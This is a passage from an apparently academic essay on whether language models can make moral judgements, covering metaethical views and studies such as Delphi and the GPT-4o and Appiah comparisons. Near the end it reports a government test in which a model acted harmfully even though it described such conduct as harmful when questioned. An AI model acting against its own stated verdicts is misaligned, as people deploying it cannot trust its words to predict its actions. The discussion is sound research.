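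Inferring a definition is not in itself a moral decision either, because the result only describes what people think. Somebody makes moral decisions before and after that step, first by choosing whom to ask and which candidate definitions to offer, and later by treating the majority's answer as the standard. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiment, people made those decisions and the program inferred the definition.

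Step 1 looks strongest when applied to choosing a metric. The reasons for preferring one metric to another concern what people deserve, what caused the differences between them and which errors are worse. Someone who weighs those reasons and concludes that equal error rates are fairer has made a moral judgement. But someone could also select a metric without weighing them. Narayanan notes that technologists sometimes take whichever option is most convenient to implement, and a coin toss would also produce a result. The applicants have to live with the outcome either way, so these are moral decisions in the sense that something moral is at stake, but they only settle which formula will run and do not amount to a view about what is fair.

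Laying down a definition is a moral decision too, but a slightly different one. The director might think that equal error rates would be fairest and still sign a policy of equal selection rates, because the staff will accept it or the lawyers advise it. She is deciding what to require of people, including those who disagree.

ALBERT only applied a definition, so step 1 does not apply to it, and it is a poor example for the argument. The language model that the firm's colleague had in mind is a harder case, because the proposal was for it to choose the definition. Recent evidence is only slightly relevant here. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared how often 11 language models called a division of goods fair under several formal notions of fairness, from strict to lenient. The two smallest models did so about equally often under the strictest and most lenient notions, while larger models distinguished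 between them more. A model that can tell two conceptions of fairness apart has an ability needed to choose between them, but it could still pick one the way the coin does.

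## What it takes to make a moral judgement

Suppose the firm's managers ask a language model which metric would be fairer for their shortlist, and it answers "equal error rates" with a paragraph of reasons. A coin toss could have produced the same answer, though not the reasons. According to step 2 of the argument, only moral agents can make moral decisions. If that is a claim about ability, it is true only if judging requires more than producing an answer and only moral agents can meet that further requirement.

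The model may have predicted what people who write about hiring tend to call fair, which is different from judging. A historian can report what the Spartans thought of cowardice without agreeing with them. Psychologists sometimes test the two separately. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers with different levels of psychopathic traits were asked whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. Tests of language models seldom make this distinction. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most check whether a model's verdicts match people's, a test that a good predictor would pass.

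A model may believe that equal error rates are fairer, or it may favour them in a way that affects what it does next. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the belief or the stance that makes a verdict a moral judgement. The question is rarely pressing when people are judging, because they usually have both.

### Judgement as belief

Cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a belief, so it can be true or false. *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) describes the attractions of this view. People who disagree about a quota assume that they cannot both be right, and they sometimes change their minds when they learn more. Moral sentences also work in arguments as other sentences do. Someone who says "if unequal error rates are unfair, this software is unfair" has not condemned anything. If they also accept that unequal error rates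 are unfair, it follows that the software is unfair. The argument is valid only if "unfair" means the same thing in both premises. That is hard to explain if the word serves to express disapproval, because the "if" sentence expresses none. Philosophers call this difficulty the Frege–Geach problem.

If cognitivists are right, a system without feelings can make moral judgements provided it can have beliefs about what is fair. *Are language models rational?* (2024) begins with a quick argument that language models have beliefs, because they know that Paris is the capital of France and knowledge is a kind of belief. But a mind can represent things without believing them, as when someone imagines Paris under snow, so an internal state must meet further standards to count as a belief. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, objects that a language model in the strict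 sense only takes in a sequence of text and returns probabilities for what comes next. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive, because the idea of belief is tied to behaviour. This objection is weaker against the larger systems that people also call language models, which hold conversations and carry out tasks.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests avoiding the dispute by defining "generalized" beliefs and desires that do not require a mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a model's outputs to infer a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief in something. They then tested whether this number predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs.

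Such a belief may still be about popular opinion instead of fairness. A model that believes "most people would call this shortlist unfair" will answer most questions just like a model that believes "this shortlist is unfair". Their answers will differ only where the majority is mistaken. A model would therefore give better evidence of moral belief if it sometimes disagreed with prevailing opinion, gave reasons that bear on the case, and kept its view when someone reworded the question.

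Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets a higher standard. On Lu's account, a system has its own ethics if it can work out which principles it should follow, form intentions based on those principles, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. It does not need feelings or consciousness. Lu denies that current language models meet this standard, partly because they generate apparent moral judgements by predicting the next piece of text. That reason does not fit the rest of the account, which concerns what a system can do rather than how it does it. Lu credits AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, with insight into the game, even though it chooses moves by calculating its chances of winning. Lu's better evidence comes from studies in which models' written reasoning was only weakly related to whether their final answers were correct. If a model's stated reasons have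 little to do with its verdict, they are poor evidence that it reached the verdict by moral reasoning.

### Judgement as attitude

Expressivists think that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing an attitude towards stealing, not describing it. This would explain why two managers can agree on every figure about the applicants and still disagree about what is fair, and why people tend to act on their moral views.

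Emotivism, the simplest form of expressivism, holds that moral judgements express emotions. If emotivists are right, a system without feelings makes no moral judgements, however well it talks. Emotional language would not show that it had feelings. Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, used reinforcement learning to make language models express more feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The models did so, but they also answered questions less truthfully. Because the training rewarded them for expressing feelings, the increase is not evidence that they felt more.

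Lu argues against emotivism that a future system might have every moral capacity but no emotions, and that emotivism would then be a poor account of its judgements. An emotivist can reply that such a system would not make moral judgements at all. Lu's example cannot settle this disagreement, because Lu stipulated at the outset that feelings were unnecessary.

Other expressivists have less emotional attitudes in mind, such as accepting a norm. Lu uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions as plans that guide later deliberation, and points out that people can intend to keep a promise even when they have little desire to. A hiring system might be committed to equal error rates in a similar sense if it rejected shortlists that violated them, looked for ways to restore them, and kept to them when a manager pressed for a favoured candidate. A thermostat also restores what it is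 set to maintain, but the hiring system might differ in that it could give up the norm in response to a good objection. If that is enough for an attitude, some expressivists could allow that a machine without feelings makes moral judgements. They would still have to answer the Frege–Geach problem. One answer they have offered is that "if" sentences express attitudes towards combinations of other attitudes.

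### Whether a judgement must come with a motive

Motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action right without being at least slightly motivated to do it. Externalists hold that even a reliable connection between judgement and motive depends on what the person happens to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the dispute with a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Both sides expect her to stop protesting. Internalists say she stops because a motive comes with the judgement itself. Externalists say she wants to do what is right, and her new belief changes what she thinks that requires. The internalist Michael Smith objects that a good person cares directly about justice or the welfare of loved ones, and that caring only about "doing the right thing", whatever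 it turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. Externalists answer that a person can care about both.

Internalism is also a premise in a well-known argument against cognitivism. If moral judgements always motivate, and beliefs never motivate by themselves, then moral judgements are not beliefs. Most cognitivists deny one of the premises, but a few, including Smith, accept refined versions of both and reject the conclusion.

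It is unclear what a motive would be in a machine. Frank and Klincewicz call this a mystery, and wrote in 2016 that an AI on its own can behave but cannot act. Developers now deploy language models as agents that carry out tasks, so there is more conduct to examine. One test is whether a model that schedules video interviews would stop if someone persuaded it that they were unfair. If its conduct changed whenever its verdict did, as the protester's did, it would have something that functions as a motive. If it condemned the interviews but kept booking them because a manager had told it to, an internalist could credit it with a moral judgement only by finding a weaker motive that the instruction overrode.

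| View | What a moral judgement requires | Could a system without feelings qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism with externalism | A belief that something is right, wrong, fair or unfair | Yes, if it can have such beliefs |
| Cognitivism with internalism | Such a belief, along with some motive to act on it | Only if it also has something that counts as a motive |
| Emotivism | An emotion that the judgement voices | No |
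| Other forms of expressivism | An attitude, such as accepting a norm | Perhaps, if the attitude need not be felt |

Even the answer "no" does not quite establish step 2, because a moral agent both acts for moral reasons and can be held responsible for what it does. A four-year-old who protests that her brother got the bigger slice is judging the division unfair, and she has the feelings that accompany such a judgement, but few people would hold her responsible for much. If small children make moral judgements, then doing so does not require full moral agency, and step 2 needs either a weaker idea of agency or a stronger idea of decision.

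### People who know what is right and do not care

Internalists and externalists often argue about the amoralist, an imaginary person who knows what is right but is not moved by it at all. Externalists say that because we can imagine such a person, moral judgement does not necessarily motivate. Internalists reply that the amoralist either has not grasped moral concepts or is not sincere. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, as when an unrepentant criminal tells the court that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning roughly that others call it wrong. A language model that used "unfair" for whatever people call unfair would be using the word in much the same way.

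A harder case for internalists is someone who has helped the sick and poor for twenty years because she thought it her duty, and who now feels that she has done enough. She is not depressed, and she still thinks that she ought to help, but the thought no longer moves her. Some internalists therefore count a judgement as moral if related judgements, such as her own earlier ones, come with motivation. Others count a belief as moral if beliefs with that content motivate people in her community. Language models learn their moral vocabulary from people who are motivated by such beliefs. If a model belonged to their community in the relevant sense, this second view would have the odd result that the model's verdicts could count as moral judgements even though nothing moved it. But it is at least as hard to say whether a model belongs to that community as whether it makes moral judgements.

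Psychopaths interest philosophers because they look like real amoralists. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reported a difference between what people with these traits would choose and what they judged right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015), however, found in three studies that psychopathy impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about physically hurting them, the kind most earlier research had used. Larsen cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants that found no robust differences in moral judgement and could not rule out that psychopathic people are as disposed to make such judgements as anyone else.

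The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, an area at the front of the brain, are another counterexample to internalism. They reason normally and their moral verdicts match other people's, but they often fail to act on them. Their skin also lacks the usual electrical response to emotionally charged material, which Roskies takes as a sign that motivation is missing. Her critics reply that the patients are motivated after all, or that they are only reporting what other people consider right or wrong, not making moral judgements of their own.

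More questionnaires will probably not end this dispute, because they record verdicts, and both sides already expect psychopaths to give mostly normal ones. In *Psychopathy and internalism*, Kumar (2020) tries to avoid the deadlock by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, meaning a category that researchers discover instead of defining in advance. He argues that psychopaths have an impaired capacity for moral judgement, which is neither fully present nor fully absent. If so, they are not a counterexample to internalism, but internalism cannot explain their deficits either. If the capacity comes in degrees, a language model might also have part of it, and there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it makes moral judgements.

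Comparing machines with psychopaths can also mislead. If psychopaths do make moral judgements, then moral judgement does not require moral motivation, which removes one obstacle for machines. But psychopaths also have beliefs and desires and know what it is like to be cheated, and a language model might lack all of that. If psychopaths only use moral language without making moral judgements, then even a human can talk about morality fluently and mostly conventionally without judging. In that case, a machine's fluency is very weak evidence that it makes moral judgements.

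### Different projects under one name

Frank and Klincewicz conclude that what engineers would have to build to create "an AI that makes moral judgments" depends on the metaethical views they start from. Moral realists, who think that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, can try to build a "moral microscope" that detects facts people have missed. Anti-realists think there are no such facts to detect, but they can still build a simulation of how people judge, flaws included, which Frank and Klincewicz compare to a weather-forecasting model. Realists could build such a simulation too, as a model of human psychology.

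The colleague at the firm who wanted the system to work out what "fair" means was asking for something like the microscope, but a model trained on human text and human preferences looks more like the forecasting model. A system like the microscope would also be hard to verify, because the managers could check its answers only against their own considered judgements. Whenever it disagreed with them, they would have to decide whether it had discovered something or malfunctioned.

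Frank and Klincewicz then argue that the easiest combination of metaethical views to implement in a machine is anti-realism, cognitivism and externalism, because the machine would need neither access to moral facts, nor emotions, nor motives. The nearest existing theory is fictionalism, which holds that moral claims are systematically mistaken but useful enough to keep making. They prefer cognitivism partly because computers already process sentences, and sentences can express beliefs. But a printer also processes sentences, so this ability does not show that a machine has beliefs to express. Frank and Klincewicz acknowledge that being easy to implement does not make a view correct.

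In *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (2018), Klincewicz and Frank consider the risks of basing a machine on moral realism or anti-realism. Nobody has an agreed method for discovering moral facts, so a realist machine might confidently recommend the wrong patient for a liver transplant. An anti-realist machine would be more like an "automated food critic", with sophisticated opinions that nobody has a reason to prefer to their own. It might also entrench its designers' values. Klincewicz and Frank judge realism the riskier assumption, but they think anti-realism undermines the reason for building a moral adviser at all.

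### The son and the app

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that all such projects misunderstand ethics. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. Zack left no instructions, and Adam is his only child. If the doctors stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued throughout his career for doing what is best for the greatest number, though in his own life he often put his family first. Adam loves him and does not know what to do. A friend recommends an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam does what the app suggests and sleeps well that night.

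Sparrow expects readers to find this a caricature of moral reasoning. He compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets an engineer at a garage diagnose his car. Neither seems shallow, and if the advice is wrong, each can tell himself that he acted sensibly on the information he had. Adam can't console himself this way, because any remorse he later feels will be about *his* decision. Sparrow says that one person could make a decision for another in mathematics or engineering, because the same considerations apply to both, but that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person.

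Sparrow argues that Adam's character and history are part of the problem Adam faces, and that his thinking can be deep or shallow, compassionate or sentimental, in ways that have no equivalent in calculating interest. Sparrow does not mean that ethics is a matter of opinion, or that Adam can make his choice right by approving of it. He takes this account from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita.

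He also takes an account of moral advice from Gaita. Sparrow accepts that Adam may seek advice, and that any person or book can explain a theory to him or offer a new way of framing the dilemma. But the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced something similar, and its weight depends on the adviser's life and on how seriously they speak. A sentence that is profound when one person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, because they have no lives that could give their words weight and no expressive faces or bodies by which people could tell a wise machine from a foolish one.

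Finally, Sparrow argues that a machine cannot act ethically itself, because no decision it makes is a decision *for it*. For that to change, it would have to make sense to say that guilt had blighted the machine's life or that forgiveness had transformed it. He struggles to imagine this ever making sense. Until it does, he says, the people who design or use these systems make the ethical decisions.

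### What the app case proves

Adam would look no wiser if he had telephoned the panel of ethicists and obeyed them. Sparrow would agree, because he thinks nobody escapes responsibility for a moral decision by taking advice, whoever gives it. This part of his argument is about delegation, so it does not show that machines are worse than people at moral judgement. The case against machines depends on his claims about moral authority and remorse.

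In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the example. Hal is an AI that has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Nobody knew Adam's father better than Adam did, but he is too distressed to decide and time is running out. Because Hal knows him better than anyone else does, he asks it what someone with his values, and a father with Zack's, should do. He accepts that he will have to live with the result. Gogoshin thinks that this Adam deserves no criticism, which seems right. But Hal's skill is prediction, and Gogoshin concedes that it may have no values of its own. The revised case shows that a machine can give good advice in a personal dilemma, but it doesn't show that a machine can make moral judgements.

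Gogoshin's other replies bear more directly on judgement. Dilemmas are only a small part of moral life, and most wrongdoing comes from selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention in people who know well enough what is right. Remorse may be essential to how humans are moral without being essential to morality, so perhaps a machine could notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without being able to feel remorse. Someone might also read the tea towel's message and decide to live by it without knowing who wrote it. Sparrow could say that the reader supplies the seriousness, but the sentence still gave the reader a reason, which can be good whatever its source.

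The firm's question also differs from Adam's. Adam's love for his father properly affects what he should do, but the director's affections should not affect a rule for ranking 500 strangers. If they did, the applicants would have grounds for complaint. If the director left, her successor would face the same question and have largely the same reasons. Suppose the director reads in the language model's output that the firm's appraisal scores reflect biased managers. That fact is a consideration for her, her successor and every applicant. By Sparrow's own test, the question therefore looks closer to Brian's mortgage than to Adam's dilemma, although, unlike the mortgage question, it has no agreed method for checking the answer.

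Sparrow could answer that somebody still has to adopt the rule and may come to regret it. He counts mortgage foreclosures and medical diagnoses among the ethically loaded decisions that machines already make, and he would presumably add hiring. That answer preserves his point about responsibility, but it does not show that the reasoning behind a hiring rule depends on who does it. He would need to show this to exclude a machine from that reasoning.

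A question can be less personal without being technical. *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (Tafani, 2022) argues that technology companies avoid democratic control by presenting public questions of injustice as problems for engineers. Tafani also denies that algorithms can have the skills moral judgement requires, and compares a language model's understanding to that of an old typewriter. That comparison is hard to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's finding about beliefs, but her political objection does not depend on the comparison.

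Personal experience can matter in public questions too. Someone rejected by video-interview software may notice a humiliation that the managers had not considered, and the managers have good reason to listen, partly because it happened to that person. A language model might describe the same humiliation accurately from what others have written, but the managers would have to ask their own applicants to find out whether the description was true of them.

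## What tests of machine moral judgement have found

If step 2 is a claim about ability, the moral judgements of a system that is not a moral agent should fall short in some way that better engineering cannot fix. Hardly anyone has designed a study to test this, so applying the results to the argument takes some care.

### A moral textbook for machines

Delphi is probably the best-known attempt to train a system on moral verdicts. A user types in a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a judgement, in this case "it's bad". Its developers released it in 2021, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) describes it in full. The developers took a language model built for common-sense questions and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which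 contains 1.7 million moral judgements by crowdworkers, most of them educated white Americans. This approach goes back to a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in people's moral judgements.

Delphi's judgements depend on more than alarming words. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classifies exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child as wrong, so it has not simply learned that saving children excuses everything.

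Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time on Norm Bank situations it had not seen. Jiang and colleagues compared this with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4, two general-purpose language models from OpenAI, and concluded that such models need explicit moral teaching. Both models are several generations old, so the gap is now mostly of historical interest. It was also narrower than it looks, because GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the researchers put some examples into its prompt, without any change to the model. The examples probably taught it more about the kind of answer these crowdworkers gave than about right and wrong. Delphi itself reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the examples, which suggests that much of its skill came from the language model it was built on.

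A score of 92.8% measures agreement with crowdworkers, who can be wrong. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, illustrate this with a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. If most people believe that division always makes numbers smaller, the program will give that answer too, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

### Whether average opinion is ethics

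Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, trace the problem to the training objective. A system like Delphi learns by reducing −Σ log p(j | s), where p(j | s) is the probability it gives to a person's judgement j of a situation s. Suppose 100 crowdworkers judge one situation, and 80 write "it's wrong" while 20 write "it's okay". If the model gives "it's wrong" a probability of p, its total error is −80 log p − 20 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.8, so the model with the lowest error reproduces the 80–20 split. Even if the 20 had the better arguments, setting p to 0.2 would raise the error from about 50 to about 133, and training would push p back towards 0.8.

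Talat and colleagues argue that an average of this kind cannot replace ethics, because people work out their ethics by debating and by dissenting from norms they once accepted. A poll records only the views its respondents held when they answered.

Majority opinion can also contradict itself. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that combining many people's judgements may produce an inconsistent set. This can happen with only three annotators judging the firm's hiring software.

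| | Are the appraisal scores biased? | If they are biased, is the software unfair? | Is the software unfair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another. A majority thinks that the scores are biased, a majority thinks that biased scores would make the software unfair, and a majority thinks that the software is not unfair. A model that matched the majority on every question would score 100%, but none of the three annotators could defend its combined answers.

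Some of Talat and colleagues' complaints are about the data. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice. It says "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, though the first is a question of health and the second of religious law. Better data might fix this, but it would not answer their main objection that a system that tells users what is wrong is prescribing, whatever its developers call it. They consider any such model "unsafe at any accuracy".

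Jiang and colleagues repeat that Delphi only describes people's views, and that they released the judgements without necessarily endorsing them. They add that learning from many people's views reduces the influence of the researchers' own. They accept that crowdworkers' shared prejudices get into the system, and propose to remedy this by combining the system with principles imposed from above.

The dispute is partly about wording. If Delphi answered "about 80% of our annotators would call this wrong", few people would take it for a moral ruling. It answers "it's wrong", and someone who has asked whether to do something will probably treat that as advice. But Talat and colleagues' point concerns the output's effect on readers. It leaves open whether anything in Delphi judges, since a road sign can also prescribe an action without judging. So neither side's account makes Delphi a counterexample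 to step 2, because its developers say that it predicts judgements and its critics deny that it has the agency to answer for them.

### Advice that readers prefer

Language models give reasons along with their verdicts, and people seem to like the reasons. Danica Dillion and colleagues tested this in two studies published in 2025. In the first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by an early ChatGPT model slightly above those of other people. The second compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance.

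In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that crowdworkers reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. GPT-4o also used more moral and more positive language than Appiah did, which could explain part of its lead. Style may also explain why raters preferred GPT-4's explanations to those of university students in an earlier experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to how the answers were written.

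Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have read his answers, and they showed it one of his earlier replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters included clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and people recruited online. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants had to choose between the two, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time.

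The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, which partly answers Marcus. But there were only 11 experts, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for or against GPT-4. They also rated how useful the advice was, which doesn't show whether it was correct. Terwiesch told *Scientific American* that a persuasive writer can convince people that advice is good. He said GPT-4 had learned "to pretend to be Dr. Appiah", though a good imitation of a wise man's advice will contain a fair amount of his wisdom.

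In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked some participants whose advice they would want before they had read any, and they chose a human expert in 72.6% of cases. Participants who read both answers chose the human expert in 53.2% of cases when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Much of the initial resistance to machine advice was evidently about its source, and reading the advice removed most of that resistance.

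If ordinary readers and a few experts can recognise good moral advice, these studies make it hard to maintain that only a moral agent can produce it. Defenders of step 2 can still argue that producing good advice is not the same as judging.

### Right answers for the right reasons

In *Nature* in 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a way to distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The philosopher Joshua May, one of the researchers, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that talk of models' moral expertise presumes "a capacity that we don't have tests for".

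Language models can answer many moral questions from memory, because their training data included most of the dilemmas that psychologists and philosophers have devised, together with the commentary on them. Tests designed for people guard against human biases and errors, but not against memorised answers. The group therefore wants new questions that a model cannot pass by guessing what the questioner hopes to hear. One of its own involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, a case that has presumably been discussed little elsewhere.

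Models can also be brittle, meaning that small changes to a question produce large changes in the answer. May and his colleagues cite a case in which researchers asked models identical questions in two formats, multiple choice and brief open-ended answers, and sometimes got opposite verdicts. Kilov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers reversed models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing anything morally relevant. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise describes models as inconsistent when they apply moral judgements to conflicts between values.

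A model whose verdict depends on the format of a question is responding at least partly to something morally irrelevant. But people do this too. Talat and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than when they read a description. If such inconsistency ruled out moral judgement, many moral agents would be incapable of it. Inconsistency is better evidence of how reliable a judge is than of whether it can judge at all.

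The group's proposed test varies many details of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and checks which ones change the answer. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week should make no difference. The firm's managers could try this on their own question. The model might reasonably change its preferred metric if told that the appraisal scores come from biased managers, but it should not do so because the question lists the metrics in a different order or asks for a tick instead of a paragraph.

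A model that passed would be doing more than reciting, but it could still be predicting opinion, since most people also excuse the surprise party and ignore the day of the week. Ruling that out would be hard because researchers would have to agree on some cases in which popular opinion is mistaken.

Morality also varies between cultures, and clever test questions will not solve this. The group suggests that a global initiative may have to develop tests for different cultures. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports a study in which models predicting moral opinions overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other societies.

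May does not think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. If he is right about future systems, the ability reading of step 2 becomes harder to defend. A competent system would produce its answers because of moral considerations, which is close to judging for moral reasons, and the definition of competence does not require that anyone could blame the system for wrong answers. Defenders of step 2 would have to show that responsibility is necessary for judging well, not only for being accountable for the result.

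### Noticing what matters

Many tests give away part of the answer in the question. If a firm's managers ask a model to choose between equal error rates and equal selection rates, they have already told it what the moral issue is. They could instead give it the firm's files and check whether it flags the odd-looking appraisal scores. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all of the 69 papers they surveyed state the moral facts in advance, which they liken to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading the last 1%. Only three papers tested whether a model could identify when it needed more information.

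Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much the way a case is presented matters. In the first, six language models and a group of laypeople responded to 12 cases from earlier research. They identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the responses in pairs. The researchers used these comparisons to give each system a score β, with the laypeople's score fixed at 0. A system with score β beats the laypeople with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so it beat the laypeople about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the laypeople at any of the five tasks, even though the researchers had picked the best of several human responses to each case.

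The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant details left among irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score, −0.35, which corresponds to winning about 41% of the time. Two of the three also did worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the laypeople at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

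Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and conclude that the usual tests may substantially overestimate models. The direction of the result supports them, but the effect is modest, and the two experiments differed in their raters and in the human responses used as the standard. At least as important is their finding that raters in the second experiment judged responses from professional moral philosophers no better than those from laypeople. Either philosophers have no advantage in such cases, or lay raters cannot recognise it. If they cannot recognise it, the ratings that put GPT-4o ahead of Appiah are weaker evidence than they seemed.

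The experiment gives little support to step 2. GPT-4o was no more a moral agent than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, yet it identified the relevant features about as well as people did, so a lack of moral agency was probably not what held the weaker models back. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the best systems now probably reason about morality better than the median human, and suggests that sceptics try one on a dilemma of their own. That is a reasonable suggestion, although a reader who types out a dilemma has usually already selected the relevant details.

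### Hard choices with the same answer

In the Harvard working paper *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu looked for a mismatch between how models describe a choice and how they make it. They used a protocol from psychology with three kinds of trade-off. A *taboo* trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as workers' safety against profit. A *tragic* trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as workers' safety against protecting the environment. A *routine* trade-off involves only ordinary values, such as higher pay against a shorter commute. In April 2025 they ran four models through the protocol 15 times each.

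| Trade-off | Average difficulty rating | Chose option 1 | Chose neither | Chose option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |

Models rated tragic choices much harder than taboo ones, as people do. But where people split roughly evenly between the two options in a tragic choice, the models chose the first in 52 of 60 trials, favouring workers' safety or flood prevention. Hubbard and colleagues see this as expressing concern for a value while disregarding it. They suggest that people split because the options may be on a par, which the philosopher Ruth Chang describes as a relation in which neither option is better but they are not equally good.

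The charge of crocodile tears seems too harsh. A judge can find a case agonising and still decide it the same way every time, and consistency would normally count in the judge's favour. Running one model 15 times is also more like asking one person 15 times than asking 15 people, so the answers should not be expected to vary as much as a crowd's. The models may also have favoured whichever option came first, since in the routine trade-offs, too, they chose option 1 in 26 of the 29 trials where they took a side. Still, four models from different companies mostly agreed about choices that divide people. That would matter if many firms took advice from such models, because they would all get nearly the same answer to questions on which reasonable people differ.

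### Judging and behaving

All of these experiments examine a model's answers about a case. Snoswell and colleagues argue that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will behave accordingly. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that a model had acted harmfully during one of its tests. When the institute's researchers separately asked the model about such conduct, its answers often described it as harmful.

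Motivational internalists could take this as some evidence that the model's verdict was not a moral judgement, but externalists need not. Either way, it matters to anyone who would let a model run a hiring process because it wrote a good essay on fairness.

None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether a model's justification had produced its verdict. In the more recent *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) set out to evaluate how models reason about moral questions as well as the outcomes they reach. Their co-authors include two of Delphi's developers, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine. Researchers could test whether a verdict depends on the written reasoning by altering a step and seeing whether the verdict changes.

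### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

Researchers usually measure progress in AI with benchmarks, which pair test questions with a way of scoring the answers. They do not agree on what an ethics benchmark should score. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* points out that recent tests use different definitions of moral competence and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin criticise ETHICS, one of the most cited tests, and argue that a valid benchmark requires a clear understanding of what ethics is. In one sample of ETHICS questions about duties, a model could have answered 18% correctly just by knowing what is physically impossible.

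LaCroix and Luccioni argued in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025 that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark needs correct answers to score against. Researchers have often taken benchmark questions from moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers created these dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions, and LaCroix and Luccioni hold that they have no right answer by design.

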